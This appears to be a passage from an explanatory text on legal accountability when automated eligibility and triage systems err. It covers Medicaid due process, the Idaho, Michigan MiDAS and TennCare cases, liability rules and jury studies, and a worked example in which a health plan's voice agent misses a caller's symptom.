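Federal evidence rules, which most states follow in some form, bar the use of a later system repair or an offer to pay medical bills as proof of negligence. This addresses a worry lawyers may have, that correcting an error quickly looks like an admission of fault. Staff are also more likely to report the next error if the organization leaves blame until last.

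### Notice, a hearing and continued benefits

In the United States, three rights help Medicaid members get errors corrected: a written notice with reasons, a hearing, and in many cases continued benefits until the hearing is over. These rights originate in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not cut off welfare payments without first giving the recipient a hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee summarised the current Medicaid rules in *A.M.C. et al v. Smith* (2022). A notice must give the specific reasons for ending coverage, cite the specific regulations, and explain how to get a hearing and when benefits continue.

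The deadlines depend on who made the decision.

| | The state agency ends coverage | A Medicaid health plan cuts a service |
|---|---|---|
| Usual advance notice | At least 10 days | At least 10 days |
| Where the appeal goes | The state | The plan, then the state |
| Time to appeal | Set by the state, up to 90 days | 60 days to the plan, then 90 to 120 days for a state hearing |
| To keep benefits meanwhile | Appeal before coverage ends | Ask within 10 days of the notice, or before the cut takes effect if that is later |
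| Usual time for a decision | 90 days | 30 days from the plan, or 72 hours if urgent |

The deadline for keeping benefits during an appeal is much shorter than the deadline for appealing, and people easily confuse the two. Suppose a notice dated June 1 ends a woman's coverage on June 11. If she appeals on June 20, she can still win, but she may have no coverage until then. A navigator who can only help with one thing that week should help her file the appeal, and warn her that if she loses, the state may ask her to repay the cost of care she received during the appeal.

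Continued benefits also cover only what a member already has. A plan that cuts a member's authorized home care from fifteen hours to six in the middle of the authorized period has to keep providing fifteen if she appeals in time. If she asked for fifteen hours for the first time and the plan approved six, she gets only six while she appeals.

### Formulas that nobody explains

A right to reasons is of little use if the reason is a number from a formula. *K.W. v. Armstrong* dealt with this problem in Idaho, where Medicaid gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for their care. The state calculated the budgets with a formula, and in 2011 many budgets fell sharply. The notices didn't explain why, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

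The ACLU of Idaho sued in 2012 and obtained the formula. Richard Eppink, one of the ACLU's lawyers, later said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records before building the formula because they contained so many errors. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budget tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process and that participants had no fair way to challenge its results. In a later settlement covering about 4,000 people, Idaho agreed to develop a new system and explain its decisions.

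Under the ruling, an agency can still use a formula, but it should be able to tell a member which facts lowered her budget so that she can dispute any that are wrong. For example, she can answer "We reduced your hours because you were assessed as able to bathe without help" with a note from her case manager, but "The assessment tool assigned you to level 3" gives her no specific fact to dispute. If a vendor keeps its formula secret, the agency may be unable to defend its decision.

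### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It cost $47 million, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). According to the appeals court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the agency programmed the software to find fraud when a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

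The system also averaged people's income, as Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* recounts. Suppose a worker earned $9,000 in the first nine weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the last four weeks. Averaging makes it look as if the worker earned $692 every week, including the four for which they claimed benefits. The agency then demanded roughly five times what it had paid out. It also took wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes.

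The errors were discovered because people appealed, and their lawyers found that the agency had no evidence for its accusations. Reporters and a member of Congress then pressed for a review. According to public records described in Government Technology, officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting the system decide alone.

The agency reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and overturned 93% of them. That figure covers only those cases, though people often quote it as the error rate of the whole system. The agency also reversed 44% of the fraud findings in cases that the computer started and an investigator then handled, MIRS News reported. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. But with 44% reversed, the findings were clearly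 unreliable even when an investigator was involved.

In all, the agency reversed 43,928 findings and refunded $20.8 million. The refunds came from the unemployment trust fund and a penalty and interest fund that MiDAS's penalties had helped to fill. About 3,000 people shared another $20 million for the damage the accusations had done. The legislature had set that money aside in 2022, according to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), so taxpayers paid for it.

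The contractors paid very little. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) held that claimants could sue two of them, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, for violating constitutional rights because they had worked so closely with the agency. Normally, only governments can be sued for such violations. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that four claimants settled for $180,000 before trial. Both companies maintained that they would have won. The settlement was less than half a percent of the roughly $41 million in refunds and settlements.

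The agency's leaders were not held liable either. A divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but held that they should not have to face a jury, as Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*.

### Renewals that judged the household

In 2023 many states found that their automatic renewals treated a family as one case. Federal rules require a state to check each person separately, because people in the same home can qualify under different limits. For example, children usually qualify at higher incomes than their parents.

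Suppose a state's wage data show that a mother earns too much for her own coverage but that her two children still qualify. The state should renew the children automatically and send a form about the mother. The faulty systems sent a form about all three, and if nobody returned it, all three lost coverage.

A caseworker checking that file would have found an unanswered form and a missed deadline, and would probably have approved the closure. The fault was in a step weeks earlier.

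On August 30, 2023, the federal Medicaid agency, CMS, told every state to check its systems for the fault and report back. By September 21, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had reported that they had it, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. CMS also required the affected states to pause paperwork-related removals of people at risk from the fault, unless the states could otherwise ensure that eligible people would keep their coverage.

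In this case, the government followed roughly the right order. It stopped the harm and restored coverage before the systems were fixed, since some states expected the repairs to take several months. Ordinary state and federal Medicaid money paid for the restored coverage. In its announcement, CMS offered nothing extra to parents who had put off a child's appointment or paid for it in cash.

### Tennessee's Medicaid system

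In 2019, TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, began using an eligibility system built by Deloitte that could approve or end coverage without a person's involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), issued after a five-day trial in a class action on behalf of more than 100,000 people, describes what went wrong.

Some of the faults affected people who had once received Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit for people with low incomes who are older or have disabilities. Special rules often let them stay on Medicaid after that benefit ends, but the new system didn't reliably load the data that identified them. Michael Hill's records ended up in the wrong category, so the software counted too much of his income and began to end his coverage.

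Other people lost coverage because TennCare confused their family with another. DiJuana Davis's family had the same case number as another family in the old system, and TennCare merged the two. It then sent Davis's letters to the wrong address and ended coverage for her and her five children when she didn't reply. She found out when she phoned, and couldn't have an operation that TennCare had already approved.

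Appeals should have caught such errors, but TennCare had made it hard to appeal. It refused hearings to people whose appeals, in its view, raised no "valid factual dispute", and it refused exceptions or hearings to people who said a letter had never arrived. For more than three years its notices cited a 95-page set of rules as the legal basis for a decision. They also didn't mention the right to send missing papers within 90 days and have coverage restored. Faith Grace, a plaintiff whose disabilities make it hard for her to collect her mail, got her benefits back by submitting the papers on the last of those 90 days.

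TennCare argued that its software checked every category and that the mistakes came from bad data, staff errors or other defects. In Patrick Guyton's case, for example, an employee looked for a marker in the "normal place", didn't find it, and overlooked other evidence that he was eligible. The judge accepted that this happened but rejected it as a defence. He wrote that the errors of the system and the workers "are ultimately TennCare's errors and mistakes".

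He found that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Constitution and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The plaintiffs failed to prove some of their other claims, and they hadn't asked for damages. TennCare had restored coverage to all but one of the named plaintiffs by August 2022, which is partly why the court refused an emergency order that year. The 2024 ruling isn't final, as the court confirmed in its *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024). The *Litigation* page of the Tennessee Justice Center, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, describes the case as ongoing and reports no final remedy.

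Deloitte wasn't a defendant. It has earned about $823 million from Tennessee, according to an investigation cited in WPLN's *A court ruling against TennCare drops while Medicaid politics shift*. A TennCare official had the final say on the system's design, so the state had good reason not to blame only its contractor. The people who lost coverage couldn't easily find out which of the two had made the mistake. Under the ruling, they don't need to, because they can hold the state to its duties and leave the state to settle with Deloitte.

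### Liability by party

These three cases concern public benefits. If a mistake injures a patient, other defendants and other kinds of law are involved, and courts have not yet tested much of that law in cases about AI. The table describes U.S. law.

| Party | Settled | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Liable for harm caused by care below the professional standard | When following or ignoring AI falls below it |
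| Employer | Liable for employees' negligence at work | Whether too little time to check AI is itself negligence |
| Public agency | Must give notice and hearings, and answers for its contractors' determinations | How far members can sue under the Medicaid Act, and when they can get damages |
| Health plan | Answers to the state for its own and its subcontractors' work | Whether it owes damages for a denial that software drove |
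| Vendor | Owes its customer what the contract promises | Whether an injured patient can sue it directly |

A malpractice plaintiff has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonable clinician in the same field would have done, and that this caused the injury. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to AI. A doctor who gives standard treatment is usually safe from liability, even if the AI recommended something unusual that would have worked better. Departing from standard treatment on the AI's advice puts the doctor at risk of liability. So the law gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. This could change if using a good tool becomes standard practice, because ignoring it might then count as negligence.

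An injured patient is most likely to get money from the worker's employer, which generally has to pay for an employee's negligence on the job. The patient might also sue the hospital or plan for its own choices, such as buying a tool it never tested or giving nurses one minute per case. This second kind of claim fits many AI failures better, but courts have little experience with it.

Federal courts can generally order states to follow federal law in future, but not to compensate people for past violations. State law may allow damages. The $20 million settlement in Michigan followed a July 2022 ruling by the state's supreme court that let the claimants seek damages under the state constitution.

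Suits like the one in Tennessee may also have become harder. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, the US Supreme Court held in 2025 that patients couldn't sue to enforce Medicaid's rule on free choice of provider. It's unclear how many of the program's other rules patients can still enforce through lawsuits. This uncertainty doesn't affect claims that a state violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

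A member's quickest remedy against a health plan is an appeal, which can restore a service but doesn't pay for an injury. The UnitedHealth lawsuit over nH Predict may show whether a plan that promised human review owes its members money if it uses software instead, but the case concerns Medicare and the court hasn't decided it.

A patient who wants to sue a vendor usually has no contract with it. Product liability law could help because it can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but American courts disagree on whether software is a product. A European Union directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can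 still dispute whether the system caused the injury.

### What mock jurors think of clinicians who disagree with AI

Because so few cases have been decided, researchers have asked ordinary people how they would judge. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented about 2,000 American adults with a scenario in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice.

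Participants judged doctors more favourably for giving standard care and for following the AI. If the AI recommended standard care, a doctor who accepted the advice was safer than one who rejected it. But if the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting it gave the doctor no similar protection. This suggests jurors may be more forgiving of doctors who follow unusual advice than Price and colleagues expected.

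In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions the AI had overlooked it too, and in others the AI had found it.

| | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed: sided with the patient | 50% | 73% |
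| Lung cancer: sided with the patient | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist's mistake is the same in both columns. In the brain bleed case, telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms removed much of the difference.

These percentages show what a worried clinician might reasonably fear, but they don't predict verdicts, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Overriding an alert leaves a record that a lawyer can later show jurors, whereas a nurse who goes along with a wrong "not urgent" can cite the software's recommendation in their defense. A service that wants its nurses to disagree with the tool when they should has to give them an easy way to record why, and keep the tool's false alarm rate on file.

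### Do frontline staff take the blame?

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents such as the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had seconds to understand a situation they rarely faced, stalled the plane. They received much of the public blame. Elish argues that automation spreads control over designers, managers and operators, but people still tend to blame whoever was nearest to the controls.

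In *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton and colleagues apply a similar argument to British clinicians. A clinician who gives a software recommendation only a quick sense check is still legally responsible for the result. The clinician can't see how the software reached its recommendation and had no say in how the developer built it. Suing the developer is difficult, so the claim goes to the clinician who signed.

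The failures in this section only partly support that claim. In Michigan and Tennessee, the state answered for the harm in court, and no caseworker paid anything. But caseworkers who aren't legally liable can still be disciplined or publicly blamed. When Michigan's health department began using AI to read food-assistance cases, a spokesperson said that eligibility staff remained responsible for all case decisions. Michele Gilman, a law professor, told Michigan Advance that accountability has to lie with agency officials: "It can't be 'our vendor screwed up' or 'the AI went haywire.'"

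Licensed clinicians are more exposed. Patients can sue them by name, and even when an insurer pays the whole settlement, a payment on a doctor's behalf is recorded in a national database that hospitals check before hiring. Licensing boards can discipline clinicians separately.

There is a good argument for keeping some of this pressure, because people who have to answer for a decision may look harder before they make it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) with students who did simulated flight tasks using an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made fewer errors. Making students accountable for other goals didn't have that effect. Patients also have a reasonable interest in having one professional who regards their case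 as a personal duty, and a nurse who can always say the hospital is responsible may feel less of that duty.

But the students could check the aid against other instruments. Accountability can make a reviewer open a doctor's letter that is in the file, but it can't help the reviewer find one that the software attached to somebody else's file. A reviewer who is punished for that kind of error will probably become defensive, sending every caller to the emergency room or staying quiet about mistakes.

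### Moving liability to institutions or vendors

One proposal is to make the hospital, plan or agency pay for errors in AI-assisted work, whether or not an employee was careless. The institution chose the tool, sets the workload and can buy insurance. It can also respond to liability by hiring more reviewers, which an individual reviewer can't do. In the hypothetical agency with 1,000 proposed denials a month, 2.4 extra workers could provide a second review and cut wrongful losses of coverage from 30 a month to 9. If each worker costs $80,000 a year, that is about $760 for every wrongful loss prevented. An agency that pays nothing for wrongful losses saves money by not hiring those workers, but if each loss cost it more than $760, hiring them would be cheaper.

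Another option is to make vendors pay for errors. They know the most about how their systems fail, and one fix can protect members in many states. But a vendor can't control whether a plan uses a scheduling tool to sort patients by urgency. Small companies might also leave the market, and buyers who expected the vendor to pay might check less carefully.

A compensation fund that pays without establishing who was at fault, like the American program for vaccine injuries, would pay patients sooner than either. But it would do little to prevent errors unless organisations with worse records paid more into it.

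The first proposal seems the best starting point. The patient or member deals with one institution, which pays and then recovers what it can from the vendor under their contract. Clinicians and eligibility workers would still answer to their employers and licensing boards for errors they could have caught with the time and evidence they had. This would keep most of the pressure on them to be careful, but a nurse would no longer be unfairly sued over software the nurse couldn't inspect. Nobody has tested this proposal for AI, and legislatures would have to change malpractice law to adopt it fully.

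### Three errors in the woman's case

The woman who told the voice agent that she was short of breath could have come to harm in at least three ways, and different people would answer for each.

**The agent misses the symptom.** It records "not working" and goes on to ask about her household. Four days later she is in hospital with a blood clot in her lung. The plan should first hold her renewal open and make sure she isn't billed for the hospital stay. Its nurses should then search recent calls for other members who mentioned breathlessness or chest pain and were never transferred, and phone them that day.

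The plan's medical director answers for this error because the director approved the symptom questions and transfer rules. If the rules were right and the software failed to follow them, the director still owes her the explanation, but the vendor has to make the repair and should bear the cost. The triage nurse has nothing to answer for because the call never reached the nurse. If the nurse had taken the call and told her to wait until Monday, the nurse would answer for that judgment, and the nurse's employer would probably be liable if the judgment was negligent.

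If she sues, the plan is the obvious defendant. She would have to show that a nurse's advice four days earlier would have prevented some of the harm. She would also have to persuade a court that the plan owed her a duty of care when she happened to mention a symptom during a call about a form, because no settled rule establishes one.

**The state wrongly refuses her exemption.** By now a specialist has diagnosed heart failure, and the agency has received the doctor's letter. But the software relies on an old claims search that found nothing, and an eligibility worker signs the refusal. She should appeal before the date on the notice to keep her coverage. The agency then has to correct the decision and look for everyone else whose medical evidence arrived after the software's last search.

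The state Medicaid agency answers to her for the mistake, whoever made it. Inside the agency, the worker is responsible if the letter was on the screen and they had time to read it. If the software never showed the letter, the policy director has to explain why the rules allowed a refusal based on an old search, and the vendor has to fix any fault in the code. She will probably get her coverage back, and the agency should cover eligible bills from any gap. She is unlikely to get money from the state for the weeks of worry.

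**A health plan cuts a woman's home care after a new score.** The plan has approved fifteen hours a week for six months. In the third month, its software gives her a new score because a questionnaire shows that her daughter lives nearby, and the software proposes six hours a week. The plan's medical reviewer signs the reduction. If she asks in time, the plan has to keep providing fifteen hours a week during her appeal. The notice should state that the hours were cut because her daughter lives nearby, so that she can reply that her daughter works nights and has never helped her wash.

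The medical reviewer answers for the decision to cut the member's hours, and the plan answers to the member and the state for the reviewer's work. A reviewer who had the case manager's notes and ignored them may also have to explain that to a licensing board. If the plan gave the reviewer only the score, or a target for average hours, the executive who set up the review that way should answer for the cut. The plan also has to find the other members whose hours fell because a relative lives nearby, and ask each of them whether that relative helps.

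If she falls in the shower and breaks her hip before anyone restores her hours, the appeal can't compensate her for the injury. She would need to sue the plan, and perhaps the reviewer, for negligence. The vendor's liability would depend on why the score was wrong. If the vendor's code misread the questionnaire, the plan could try to recover its costs under the contract. If the plan chose to count every nearby relative as a helper, the plan should pay, because the code did what the plan had asked for.
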